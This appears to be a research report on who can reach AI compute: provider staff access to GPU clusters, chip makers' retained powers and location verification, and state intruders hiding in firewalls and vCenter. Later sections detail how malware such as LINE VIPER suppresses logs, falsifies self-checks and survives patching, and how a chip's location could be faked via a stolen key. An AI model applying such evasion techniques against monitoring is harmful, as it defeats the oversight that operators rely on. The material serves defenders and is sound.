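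Nanos and colleagues checked a handful of providers for the RShim link and found it on at least one server, but the sample is too small to estimate how common the link is. A provider could easily leave it open by mistake. According to NVIDIA's manual page for *mlxprivhost*, the tool that applies the restrictions, restricting the host takes effect at once, but disabling RShim takes effect only after a power cycle. A provider that skips the power cycle could believe it has closed a link that is still open.

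A tenant that changes the software on a server's DPU may also affect the next customer to rent that server. If the provider only wipes the server's disks and installs a fresh operating system, the changes remain, because the DPU keeps its firmware and operating system in its own storage. The next customer's traffic then passes through the modified card. The tenant may not need a security flaw to modify the card, since NVIDIA's documented procedure for trusted hosts lets the host install a complete new system on it. Nanos and colleagues recommend reinstalling the DPU's software and firmware between customers. The danger is plausible, but they reported only an open link, not a tampered card.

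Zero-trust mode protects the provider from the tenant, but not the reverse. The provider still controls the card through the card's processor or BMC, and can see traffic crossing the card unless the tenant encrypts it.

### Approval by the customer

One way to restrict a provider's staff is to require the customer's approval each time they need access. At Lambda's physical-only level, the customer can grant access for a set period when a repair needs it. The customer controls the main firewall and its VPN accounts, so it can let an engineer in and block access afterwards. At the managed level, the customer can revoke Lambda's standing access at any time, and Lambda says the revocation takes effect immediately.

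A customer can revoke access only on routes it knows about and can close. The management and emergency networks on a Lambda cluster have separate firewalls, so the customer needs to know whether revocation applies to them too. Requiring approval controls who may enter and when, but it doesn't stop an engineer from leaving an extra account behind.

Who approves the access also matters. Microsoft told ProPublica that it reviews requests for maintenance on its US government cloud through a process called "Lockbox". A spokesperson said that a Microsoft employee in the United States carries out the review but would not explain how the review works. A check by a colleague may well catch mistakes and some abuse, but it does not show that the customer agreed.

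### The digital escorts

A provider can also have somebody watch the session. The best-documented example is Microsoft's "digital escorts", Americans with security clearances who supervised engineers in China working on Defense Department systems. ProPublica first reported on them in July 2025. According to its report, an engineer in China took on a support request, an escort in the United States picked it up, and the two met in a video call. The engineer then sent commands, which the escort entered into the government's cloud.

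Under this arrangement, the foreign engineer never logged in, a cleared citizen typed every command, and the session left a record. These controls are strong on paper, but many escorts could not tell what the commands did. One escort at Insight Global, a Microsoft contractor, told ProPublica: "We're trusting that what they're doing isn't malicious, but we really can't tell." The company's team of about 50 escorts handled hundreds of exchanges a month with engineers and developers in China. One of its recruitment advertisements offered pay from $18 an hour and required a security clearance, but listed technical skills only as "highly preferred".

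Matthew Erickson, a former Microsoft engineer who worked on the system, gave the example of a harmful script with a name suggesting that it fixes servers. He said the escorts would have no idea, although he thought an engineer could disrupt only a limited range of systems. He thought escorts were useful because they provided a recording and a witness. US government guidance on maintenance inside restricted offices had set a higher standard, requiring escorts to be technically qualified as well as cleared.

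Microsoft replied that its staff and contractors worked in line with government requirements, and that its global workers had no direct access to customer data or systems. It cited the escorts' training, the Lockbox review and automated code checks. Pradeep Nair, a former vice president who said he helped develop the idea, added that audit logs could alert Microsoft or the government to problems, and he called the remaining risk minimal. These safeguards may have worked. ProPublica found no proof that any escorted engineer had attacked the government, though it acknowledged that this would be difficult to know. But Microsoft relied on other controls to make up for the escorts' lack of expertise, and it gave few details for outsiders to judge them by.

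Microsoft has since stopped using engineers in China for the Defense Department's work, ProPublica reported. It declined to say whether engineers in other foreign countries would replace them or whether the escorts would continue, and it confirmed that it had used a similar arrangement in another government cloud, GCC. The department went further in September 2025 and banned technology suppliers from using staff based in China on its systems, according to Nextgov's *Pentagon bans tech vendors from using China-based personnel following a ProPublica investigation* (2025). The ban does not by itself make escorts better at understanding the commands that engineers write.

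A GPU cluster has the same problem, perhaps in a worse form. A tenant's employee who watches a vendor update a GPU tray's firmware will see a file name, a progress bar and a version number. To supervise properly, the employee would have to know in advance which file the vendor should install and check its hash before the update begins.

### Servers without an operator login

AWS, Amazon's cloud company, runs its modern rented servers on hardware and software called the Nitro System. Dedicated cards handle storage and networking, and a small hypervisor isolates customers from one another. AWS maintains that nobody, including its most senior operators, can log in to these machines or read a customer's memory. Maintenance staff can send only a limited set of commands. The system authenticates and logs each command, and none gives access to customer data.

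Under this design, AWS's engineers cannot log in to a production machine to investigate a rare fault. They have to work with the customer to reproduce it on separate test hardware. AWS accepts this inconvenience, and its openness about the drawback makes its claim about the design somewhat easier to believe.

AWS hired the security consultancy NCC Group to review the design of its Nitro System in the last quarter of 2022 (Redford, 2023, *Public Report*). The reviewers examined seven claims, including that no AWS employee can log in to a host, that the system always logs the use of administrative commands, and that hosts run only tested and signed software. Liguori, an AWS vice president, writes in *AWS Nitro System gets independent affirmation of its confidential compute capabilities* that the reviewers found no gaps in the design that would undermine these claims.

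NCC Group based its review mostly on interviews with AWS's engineers and on design documents that AWS supplied. It did not assess the Nitro hypervisor, the Nitro cards, the cards' firmware and software, or the physical security of the buildings. The report is therefore useful evidence that the design has no built-in operator login, but it cannot rule out a flaw in the code or a difference between the documents and the machines AWS runs.

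AWS has since tried to close part of that gap by formally verifying a small component of its hypervisor that controls all access to customers' memory (Saidi, *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*). Formal verification proves that a program has certain properties in every possible state, whereas testing checks only a sample of states. AWS's engineers proved, among other things, that unauthorised parties cannot read or change a virtual machine's private data. The proof assumes that the hardware and the compiler work correctly, and so far it covers the operations that start, run and shut down a virtual machine. The component is available on servers with AWS's Graviton5 processor, and Saidi does not mention GPU servers. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and the proofs, and their inspection would be stronger evidence than AWS's own announcement.

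Even if every claim holds, AWS keeps considerable power over the machines because it deploys the software that runs on the hosts and updates it in the background. Someone who could get a malicious version tested, signed and released could compromise the hosts without logging in. With Nitro, customers have to trust the people and procedures that approve new software instead of each operator. This is probably an improvement, because far fewer people can misuse the release process, and they would have to get past more checks.

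### Access through a contractor

A provider's contractors may have their own access, and customers often don't know who those contractors are. In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a small group of outsiders had been using Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model that its developer, Anthropic, had offered only to a limited set of companies because of its skill at finding security flaws. *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's account. The group met in a private Discord chat, and one member worked for an Anthropic contractor. The group used that member's access and guessed where the model was, drawing on information about Anthropic's past practices that hackers had taken from Mercor, a company that helps train AI models.

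The group reportedly got in on the day Anthropic announced the model, 7 April according to The Next Web. It was still using the model, though not for cyberattacks, when Bloomberg published its story two weeks later. Anthropic confirmed only that it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's environment. It told CBS News that it had found no breach outside that environment and no compromise of its own systems (*Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model*). CBS News says Bloomberg relied on a person familiar with the matter, so how the group got in is less certain than the investigation itself.

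If the account is right, the outsiders could use the model without permission. Nothing in the reports suggests that they could change it, stop it or control the servers it ran on. The case still shows how a contractor's access can weaken a strict policy. Anthropic chose which companies could use Mythos, but the contractor's employee could apparently share access with people Anthropic had not approved. Requests sent through a contractor's account may also look like the contractor's normal work. It is unclear whether Anthropic had noticed the activity before the press report.

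### What a tenant can test alone

A tenant with root access to its own servers can check a lot without the provider's help. SemiAnalysis offers a free program that compares a cluster's software with published minimum versions in a few minutes. The tenant can also list the accounts and login keys on its servers and check its networks for machines it doesn't recognise. NVIDIA's configuration tool, run from the host, shows whether a BlueField card is in zero-trust mode.

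| Part of the cluster | What the tenant can test | What it has to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | Accounts, keys and software versions | That nobody has changed the firmware below it |
| BMC | Whether any BMC answers from the rented servers | Who holds the passwords and who has used them |
| DPU | Whether the host can manage the card | What the card is running, and whether the provider reinstalled it after the last tenant |
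| Networks | Whether other customers' machines are visible | Whether those customers, or the provider's staff, can see the tenant's machines |
| Monitoring | Whether the tenant's dashboard shows anyone else's data | Who else can read the tenant's own logs and measurements |
| Provider's staff | Logins recorded on the tenant's servers | Access through the management network, and the names of contractors who have it |

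If a tenant can see another customer's server, the separation has failed, but seeing none doesn't rule out a failure elsewhere on the network or after the next maintenance visit. The best test uses two accounts held by the same customer and attacks one from the other, as SemiAnalysis did. The tester needs the provider's written permission, because looking for other customers' machines may break the contract.

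Customers of fully managed services can test much less, since they have no login on the servers. Even Nanos and colleagues, with root access to many clusters, had to interview providers and their customers to learn how the providers managed firmware and prepared machines. A tenant can ask the same questions before it signs, and can use the contract to require the provider to name its contractors, reinstall every DPU between customers and hand over the records of each maintenance session.

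## Can a chip maker control its accelerators after the sale?

Even a provider that names all its contractors and hands over its maintenance records depends on the company that made its chips. This is usually NVIDIA, whose GPUs are the most common accelerators (chips that speed up AI calculations). NVIDIA keeps some power over its GPUs after selling them, mainly because they run only firmware that it has signed. No public evidence shows that it can remotely switch them off or take over their workloads, but nobody appears to have published a test that rules this out.

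### The powers a maker keeps

A maker may be able to observe a machine, deny service (stop it or slow it down) or control its workload. The table gives the most that any maker could do with each retained power.

| Power | Observation | Denial of service | Control of the workload | Can the owner block it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware signing key | Only through firmware that someone installs | Yes, also by refusing to sign repairs | Only through firmware that someone installs | Partly: the owner can decline a release but can't write a replacement |
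| Updates | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, by holding them back, though known flaws then stay open |
| Licence server | Some, such as which machines are in use | Yes, for whatever needs the licence | No | Not safely, because blocking the server can itself stop the product |
| Telemetry (automatic reports on a machine's state) | Yes | No | No | Yes, by switching it off or blocking it at the firewall |
| Remote support | Yes | Yes | Yes, with an administrator's account | Yes, by closing the account and its network route |

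A chip maker can use its signing key to control an accelerator remotely only if it can also get the signed file onto the machine. In most data centres an administrator installs the file, so the owner has a chance to refuse. To undo a bad release, the owner may first have to override the server's block on older firmware. A thief who copied the key, or a government that could compel the maker to use it, would have the same power as the maker.

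Cutting the connection is the owner's usual defence, but it may cause the failure the owner fears if the software depends on a licence server. Software that has to renew its licence every month will run for weeks without a connection and then stop. Some makers let customers run the licence server on their own network, which removes the maker's daily influence, but the maker can still refuse to issue the next licence.

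An owner can knowingly agree to any of these powers, but not to a hidden shutdown function.

### The dispute over the H20

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned NVIDIA over the H20, a GPU that NVIDIA sold in China. In a statement quoted by TRT World (2025), the regulator claimed that American AI experts had revealed "mature" technology for tracking NVIDIA's chips and shutting them down remotely, and noted that US lawmakers wanted tracking in exported chips. Citing three Chinese laws on cybersecurity and data, it told NVIDIA to explain the risk of a "backdoor", a hidden way into a system, in the H20 and to submit supporting material. Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025) points out that a summons is not normally a penalty under Chinese law. The US government had allowed H20 sales to China to resume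 about two weeks before the summons, according to CTV News.

NVIDIA replied the same evening that its chips had no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely. It repeated the denial in a blog post, *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*. In this debate, a kill switch is a built-in control that can disable a chip remotely without its user's consent.

Neither side supported its public statements with technical evidence. The regulator did not name the experts, describe a test or release a recording of suspicious traffic. NVIDIA published no design documents or independent test results with its denial. If NVIDIA gave the regulator any supporting material, neither seems to have made it public.

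The experts may have been those in a May 2025 Reuters report. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and former physicist, told Reuters that much of the technology for tracking chips was already built into NVIDIA's products, and the independent experts Reuters interviewed agreed. Foster also wanted rules to stop unlicensed chips from starting up, but that was only a proposal. If the regulator relied on this report, it supports the claim about tracking far better than the claim about remote shutdown.

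It is also much easier to prove that a kill switch exists than to prove that it doesn't. China had H20s to test, and one repeatable shutdown in a laboratory would have proved that the chip had one. The lack of any such demonstration counts somewhat against the accusation, though a security agency might prefer to keep a discovery secret.

In December 2025, while announcing monitoring software, NVIDIA again denied that its GPUs had kill switches, backdoors or hardware tracking technology. The software, as the press soon reported, could also estimate a GPU's location. This does not contradict the denial, because a program that the customer installs can estimate location without a tracking circuit in the chip. But the regulator was evidently right that these chips could feasibly be located.

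### Location from network delay

NVIDIA's location verification software estimates where a GPU is by measuring the delay in communicating with NVIDIA's servers, an NVIDIA official explained in The Star's *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling* (2025). The estimate is about as precise as those of other internet services. The software also uses the GPU's confidential computing features, which run a workload in hardware-protected memory that the machine's administrator is not supposed to be able to read or change.

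In the general method, a server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back, and the landmark times the exchange. Light in optical fibre covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the answer arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal can have spent at most five of them travelling each way:

*distance ≤ 200 km/ms × 10 ms ÷ 2 = 1,000 km*

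The chip is therefore no more than about 1,000 km away. It may be much closer, because cables take detours, routers delay messages and the chip needs time to sign. A cautious verifier would set the limit at 1,500 km, since radio signals travel through air at about 300 km per millisecond.

Someone faking a chip's location can delay its answer but can't make it travel faster than light. Shenzhen is about 2,600 km from Singapore, so a chip there would take at least 26 milliseconds to answer a landmark (a server at a known location) in Singapore over fibre. If the chip answers in two milliseconds, it is within 200 km of the landmark and cannot be in China. An answer after 40 milliseconds does not prove that anybody has moved the chip, because the network may be busy. The verifier can repeat the measurement and keep the shortest time. It can also use several landmarks, as El Español's *A la caza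 del chip de IA* (2026) describes, and find where the circles of possible locations around them overlap. The method is poor at telling which side of a border a chip is on. For example, Singapore and the Malaysian city of Johor Bahru are so close that their response times would differ by only a fraction of a millisecond.

Verifying a chip's location depends on keeping its private key secret. Scher and Thiergart (2024) warn in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that someone who extracted the key could fake the chip's location. Another device near the landmark could then answer in the chip's place. Forwarding the landmark's question to the real chip would work less well because it would delay the answer.

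A smuggler can also disconnect the chip from the internet, and then it stops responding. That is grounds for an inspection, but the chip may just be broken. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that a chip's location does not identify its user either, since a company can rent GPUs in another country without importing any. The US Commerce Department introduced separate rules on such remote access in November 2026.

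### What an owner can inspect in Fleet Intelligence

NVIDIA made its monitoring software, Fleet Intelligence, generally available in May 2026. The customer installs a small program, the agent, on each server, and it sends readings to a cloud service that NVIDIA runs. NVIDIA's published list of everything the agent collects includes the server's public and private network addresses, the serial numbers of its GPUs and disks, and the versions of the driver and GPU firmware. The agent also takes regular readings of temperature, power, memory use, data traffic between GPUs and how busy the chips' main arithmetic units are.

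The list contains no model weights, training data or users' requests. The readings could still be revealing, because long, heavy, steady use of thousands of GPUs probably means somebody is training a large model.

An owner can check much of this directly. NVIDIA describes the agent as read-only and has published its source code. Using the commands in NVIDIA's *Usage*, the owner can run the agent offline for a chosen period and read its output in a local file. The owner can also "unenrol" a server, which stops the agent from sending data by deleting its credentials and the addresses it reports to.

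These checks have gaps. The agent needs another NVIDIA package that NVIDIA labels proprietary, so the public code is only part of what runs. Network delay is not on the list of collected items, presumably because NVIDIA's servers measure it. If so, an owner who reads the local file would see what leaves the server but not the location NVIDIA works out. The service also checks the firmware on newer NVIDIA GPUs against expected values, but NVIDIA supplies both the values and the checking service.

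NVIDIA's Fleet Intelligence software was optional at first. On 30 November 2026 the company announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it, as Martin (2026) reported in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The software covered more than 100,000 GPUs by then, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. NVIDIA wants to use it to confirm the identity and location of chips during inspections by the US export-control office, and will also inspect customers' sites itself. It has not disclosed any penalties for refusing, a timetable or exactly how it will check locations.

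These neoclouds may still be able to unenrol and stop NVIDIA from observing their machines, but they have much less freedom to do so because it could put them in dispute with their main supplier. The software does not let NVIDIA control the machines. Tom's Hardware noted when NVIDIA first described the software that the company could not use it to switch off smuggled GPUs it had found in China.

### The Chip Security Act

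The US Congress may soon require some form of tracking. Members introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it by 42 votes to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. The Senate then included it in its version of the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. On 3 December the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to keep it in the final text, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the whole bill at that point.

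The Chip Security Act would not necessarily require chips to report their location. The committee's text, quoted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to allow reliable checks for illegal diversion "to the maximum extent practicable". The main options in a US House of Representatives draft, *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), are regular audits at the customer's site, certificates from a US company that keeps control of the chips, and signals to a trusted landmark server. Rehman, a blogger who claims no legal expertise, objects that audits would have to be unannounced because customers could otherwise move the evidence first.

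Supporters point to the scale of the smuggling. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which campaigns for the Act, argues that checking chips' locations would let officials approve more sales and concentrate on suspicious cases. Without such checks, it says, officials must either restrict exports broadly or let many chips be diverted. Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology concluded that signals from the chip were the cheapest option, according to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear* (2026).

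In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Foster, who co-sponsors the Act, has since claimed that NVIDIA's representatives told him privately, "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that NVIDIA did not respond to requests to confirm his account. His account is second-hand, but it became easier to believe when NVIDIA decided, less than three weeks later, to require Fleet Intelligence for audits. It is less clear that the method would work against a well-funded smuggler who attacks the chip's key.

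### Could the mechanism itself become a way in?

NVIDIA's main argument against built-in controls is that an attacker could use them too. In its August 2025 post, it called kill switches and backdoors "a gift to hackers and hostile actors". It cited the Clipper Chip, an encryption chip that the NSA introduced in 1993, which gave the government a way to read the messages it encrypted. Researchers found flaws that would have let others tamper with the system. NVIDIA also rejected the comparison with "find my phone" features, because phone owners can choose whether to use them.

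Supporters of location checks reply that reporting a location is much less dangerous than accepting an order to shut down. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that adding a location check requires little technical change because chips already send out temperature and power readings. It says that prototypes already work on NVIDIA's H100 GPUs. It also says that the method protects privacy and does not enable government surveillance.

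The reply is convincing for a simple location check. If a chip can only sign a number and send it back, an attacker who takes over the landmark learns roughly where the chip is but can't stop it. The systems around the check add risk. An agent with administrator rights on thousands of servers would be a valuable target if an attacker could tamper with its updates, and a central list of where the world's AI chips are would interest spies. Regulators could reduce these risks by keeping the program small, opening it to outside review and leaving out any function that accepts commands.

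NVIDIA's objection applies much more strongly to the stricter bill that Foster plans for 2027. According to Infobae, the bill would require advanced chips to verify a licence before operating. A stolen licensing key or a long failure of the licensing service could then stop chips whose owners had done nothing wrong. The Chip Security Act would not provide a way to disable a GPU, even if an inspector found that it had been diverted.

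### Ruter's test in a mountain

An owner can test for some retained powers without the maker's help. In 2025, for example, Ruter, which runs public transport in Oslo, took two electric buses into a site inside a mountain, where outside signals could not reach them. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Ruter checked, among other things, whether someone could use the buses for surveillance, and found that their cameras had no internet connection, according to EMTA's *Comprehensive safety testing for cyber risks of electric buses in Oslo* (2025).

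Ruter also found that Yutong had remote access to its bus's control systems for software updates and diagnostics, which the manufacturer could in theory use to stop the bus. The VDL bus lacked that channel because it could not receive updates over the air. electrive's *Cybersecurity gaps in Norwegian Yutong buses?* (2025) reports that the Yutong bus was easy to isolate because it had only one access point to its critical functions, and that Ruter was setting up a way to delay incoming signals so that it could review updates before they reached the bus.

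Yutong disputes the finding. It says that updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, display and diagnostic functions, according to a summary of Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Nahverkehrs-praxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* criticises how Ruter published its results and reports that Ruter left the publication's questions unanswered for more than a week. Ruter's result is evidence that Yutong has a power it could misuse, but none of the published accounts describes Yutong stopping a bus.

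### The same test on a GPU server

A cluster's owner could begin by testing one server of the same model and firmware as the rest. The tester moves it to a separate network and records all its traffic with a device on the cable, because compromised software could hide traffic from a recorder on the server. The recording has to include traffic from the BMC and the DPU as well as the ordinary network ports. The tester starts the server, leaves it idle, runs a known workload for several days and asks the maker to explain each outside address the server contacted. Encryption will usually hide the contents of each message, but its destination, time and size remain visible. If Fleet Intelligence is installed, the tester can compare the amount of data in its local file with the amount that leaves the server.

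Next, the tester blocks every outside connection and keeps the workload running. If the server stops or slows down, something in it depends on an outside party. The test should last longer than any licence period, since a one-week test would miss a 30-day licence. The tester can then restore the connections one at a time to find which one the server needs.

The last stage is to repeat both measurements before and after an update. The tester saves the old firmware's hashes, updates one component and looks for new network destinations, open ports, user accounts or changes in speed. Changing several components at once would make it hard to tell which one caused a difference. The owner can also use Ruter's delay by keeping new releases on an internal server and installing them on the test machine some weeks before the rest of the cluster. If the maker offers remote support, the owner can invite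 an engineer to do a routine repair on the test server and record everything the session lets the engineer do.

These tests can reveal an active channel, but they are much worse at finding a dormant function, which is code that does nothing until something triggers it, such as a date, a particular workload or a secret number in a message. A 128-bit number has 2¹²⁸ possible values, about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and a tester trying a billion a second would need around 10²² years to test them all. Until the right number arrived, the server would behave like one without the function. Examining the firmware's code might expose the function, but makers seldom publish that code.

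The maker could also treat one customer differently, for instance by sending it an update that the test server never received. Or it could hide a command in a connection that the owner has good reason to allow. Keeping a training cluster offline would block most remote triggers, but not one that depends on the date. A server that answers requests from the public must stay online, and the trigger could arrive inside an ordinary request.

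## How do intruders stay hidden in edge devices, and how are they found?

An intruder who controls an edge device, such as a firewall, router or VPN gateway, can watch the traffic passing through it and may be able to reach the management network behind it. Since 2024, security companies and government agencies have found groups that hid in such equipment for months or years. Most of the victims they describe are telecoms companies, government bodies, law firms and technology companies, but AI clusters depend on the same kinds of device.

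### Why these devices suit a long stay

An edge device has to accept traffic from strangers, so anyone on the internet may be able to reach a flaw in its software. It also handles users' and administrators' passwords. Companies usually protect laptops and servers with endpoint detection and response (EDR) software, which watches running programs and raises an alarm if one behaves suspiciously. Many firewalls, gateways and similar appliances can't run it. In *Another BRICKSTORM*, Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues (2025), who work for Google and its incident-response company, Mandiant, add that companies often leave appliances out of their inventories and central logs.

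Virtualisation managers have the same weaknesses, although they usually sit deeper inside the network. VMware's vCenter, the most important one in these cases, is a server that administrators use to create, copy, start and delete virtual machines across a company's hardware. Someone who controls vCenter controls all of those machines, and the people who log in to it often have wide privileges elsewhere in the company.

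### From a gateway to the management network

In several break-ins that Yoder and colleagues investigated, the intruders first put malware on a network appliance, where it probably captured passwords as people logged in. They then logged in to vCenter with a valid password. In at least two cases, they copied virtual machines that stored the company's passwords or checked its users' identities. They read files from the copies' disks without switching the copies on, so the security software installed on them never ran. In one log, an intruder started copying a domain controller (the server that holds a Windows network's accounts) at 03:37 and deleted the copy 28 minutes later.

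A similar route could lead to the baseboard management controllers (BMCs) of a GPU cluster. Many GPU servers run without VMware, but the servers that manage them may well be virtual machines. An intruder on the VPN gateway might capture an engineer's password, log in to the management server as her and send the BMCs the same commands she does. Requiring a second proof of identity makes a stolen password much less useful, but it doesn't help if the intruder controls vCenter, copies the management server's disk and finds the BMC passwords stored there.

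### BRICKSTORM

BRICKSTORM, a backdoor that lets intruders return at will, runs on appliances from several manufacturers. Since March 2025, Mandiant has responded to break-ins involving it, mostly at law firms, technology companies, outsourcing companies and providers of online software. Yoder and colleagues attribute the activity to UNC5221, a group they suspect of links to China, and to related groups. The intruders went unnoticed for an average of 393 days.

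Because of that delay, investigators often could not establish how the intruders had got in, as the logs from the time of entry no longer existed. In at least one case the intruders had used a zero-day, a flaw for which the maker has no fix yet. They also ran scripts that removed traces of the entry. In several cases they had deleted BRICKSTORM, and investigators found it only in old backups. On one victim's vCenter server, the intruders installed a new copy after the victim had begun its investigation. This copy was set to stay inactive until a date months ahead, by which time the investigators might have left.

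In December 2025 the US and Canadian governments blamed Chinese state-sponsored intruders for attacks using the BRICKSTORM backdoor. CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025), written with the NSA and the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security, describes the victims as mainly government bodies and information technology companies. The intruders could also create hidden virtual machines, according to Hackread's *Chinese State Hackers Use New BRICKSTORM Malware Against VMware Systems*. If they did, they would be running their own workload on the victim's hardware as well as reading its data.

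### Salt Typhoon

Agencies from 13 countries issued a joint warning in August 2025 about Chinese state-sponsored intruders in routers worldwide. The group overlaps with the one that security companies call Salt Typhoon. According to NSA's *Countering Chinese State-Sponsored Actors Compromise of Networks Worldwide* (2025), the group concentrated on the large routers of telecoms companies but also entered government, transport, hotel and military networks. SiliconANGLE's *FBI and allies warn Salt Typhoon cyber campaign has targeted 200 US* (2025) reported that the FBI said the campaign had targeted more than 200 American companies and extended to 80 countries. The agencies drew on investigations in several countries up to July 2025, according to CISA (2025).

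The intruders succeeded by using publicly known flaws, and investigators had not seen them use a zero-day. Even so, the agencies say there is a "critical information gap" about how the group first gets in. One likely reason is that the intruders cleared logs, stopped routers from sending copies of them to central servers, and restored old settings when they finished. Some of their methods also made their commands appear to come from an address inside the network.

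The intruders were particularly interested in TACACS+, a protocol that network equipment uses to check administrators' passwords. They recorded this traffic on some routers, and could also change a router's settings to send administrators' login attempts to their own server. An operator may also use TACACS+ for the switches in a GPU cluster, in which case a stolen administrator's password could give an intruder access to many switches at once.

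The group also took over routers belonging to organisations it had no interest in, and used trusted links between providers and customers to move towards its real targets. An attacker could therefore threaten an AI company through a small internet provider's router, even if the company's own firewall is sound.

### The campaign against Cisco firewalls

On 25 September 2025, CISA (2025) ordered US federal agencies to find all their Cisco ASA and Firepower firewalls and to submit copies of the devices' memory by the end of the next day. According to the order, as quoted in FedRAMP's *Responding to CISA Emergency Directive 25-03* (2025), intruders in a widespread campaign were using zero-days to take over ASA firewalls without a password. They were also changing the read-only memory (ROM), which holds code that runs at startup. Cisco told CRN's *CISA* that it had found the flaws while investigating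 malicious activity with several governments' response teams. Cisco blamed the state-sponsored group behind ArcaneDoor, a campaign against firewalls that became public in 2024.

*RayInitiator & LINE VIPER* (2025), an analysis of the malware by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), describes two programs that work together. RayInitiator sits in the boot loader, the code that starts the operating system, and survives restarts and firmware upgrades. It loads LINE VIPER into memory. The firewalls were old models, on sale since 2012, with no Secure Boot to check the boot loader. But the software versions that LINE VIPER targeted were fully patched at the time, so installing updates promptly would not have kept the intruders out.

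LINE VIPER can record login traffic, collect the commands that administrators type and let the intruders' own devices skip the VPN's login checks. It also suppresses chosen log messages before the firewall sends them, so investigators cannot later recover them from the central log. An earlier program from the same group switched off all logging while the intruders worked, which is easier to notice. LINE VIPER can also force a restart hours later, which clears the evidence in memory.

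CISA's *Implementation Guidance for Emergency Directive on Cisco ASA and Firepower Device Vulnerabilities* warned that several organisations believed they had updated their firewalls but were still running a software version below the required minimum.

### FIRESTARTER and the limits of patching

In April 2026, CISA (2026) and the NCSC described FIRESTARTER, a backdoor for newer Cisco firewalls that survives restarts and firmware patches. Intruders had put it on a US federal agency's Firepower device in September 2025, according to Paganini (2026) in *CISA reports persistent FIRESTARTER backdoor on Cisco ASA device in federal network*. CyberScoop reported that they used it to regain access in March 2026. They no longer needed the original flaws, so patching those flaws would not have kept them out. CISA found the backdoor because its continuous monitoring of the agency's network detected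 suspicious connections.

Cisco explains that the malware persists in FXOS, the operating system underneath the firewall software. Installing the fixed release in September kept new intruders from getting in the same way, but an intruder already inside could stay. According to SecurityWeek, CISA gave federal agencies one day to check memory dumps from their devices and another six days to hard-reset them.

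Patching quickly may also have destroyed evidence. Restarting or updating a firewall before copying its memory can make FIRESTARTER harder to detect, and removing the backdoor may require disconnecting the power completely, according to WaterISAC's *FIRESTARTER Backdoor and Updated Emergency Directive for CISCO Firepower and Secure Firewall*. An agency that followed the usual advice to patch in September and found nothing in April therefore can't be sure it was never infected.

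### How long is the dwell time?

Dwell time is the time between an intruder's entry and its discovery. The published figures for these campaigns look similar but measure different things.

| Period | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 393 days | The average in Yoder and colleagues' BRICKSTORM investigations |
| About 17 months | One BRICKSTORM victim, from April 2024 to at least 3 September 2025 |
| More than three and a half years | The age of the Salt Typhoon campaign in August 2025, not the time in any one network |
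| At least eight months | The gap between the first known ROM changes on Cisco firewalls, in 2024, and the public warning |
| Nearly six months | The gap between the FIRESTARTER break-in and the intruders' return |

For comparison, Assured (2025) gives an average of 11 days for cyberattacks in general. The gap between this and 393 days partly reflects the kinds of attack in each average. Extortionists shorten the general figure by announcing themselves when they want to be paid, while spies try to stay hidden.

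The 393-day average may also be too low. Where the earliest logs had expired, investigators could count only from the oldest surviving trace. The average leaves out undiscovered intrusions, which may be the longest.

### Comparing the software with a known-good copy

NSA recommends hashing a device's firmware, both the files on disk and the software in memory, and comparing the hashes with the vendor's published values. This works against malware that nobody has seen before, because any unexplained difference is suspicious.

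Each part of the comparison misses something. In one BRICKSTORM case, the intruders added a password-stealing program to vCenter's web server entirely in memory, so a check of the disk would not have found it. RayInitiator was in the boot loader, where a check of the main firmware file would not find it. In memory, only the program code should match the original, because data such as lists of connections and users changes constantly, and an intruder can hide in that data. If nobody copied the memory before a restart, there may be nothing left to compare.

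Searching for known malware is simpler but easier to evade. Yoder and colleagues never saw the same BRICKSTORM file at two victims, so hashes from one break-in couldn't be used to identify the malware at the next. They had more success with rules that look for patterns in the code, and several companies found BRICKSTORM by running such rules over their backups. For FIRESTARTER, Cisco's threat research group, Talos, published two file names but called them "somewhat brittle" indicators. An intruder can evade them by renaming the files.

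A worse problem is that malware can falsify the checks a device runs on itself. On Cisco firewalls, LINE VIPER hides its own recordings of network traffic from the command that lists all current recordings. Malware could also falsify the hashes a device reports for itself, much as the BMC malware iLOBleed faked a firmware update. It is safer to copy the device's memory and examine it on another computer. CISA offers a free scanner, RayDetect, that looks for RayInitiator in such copies. However, the suspect device still has to produce the copy, and malware could in principle leave itself out.

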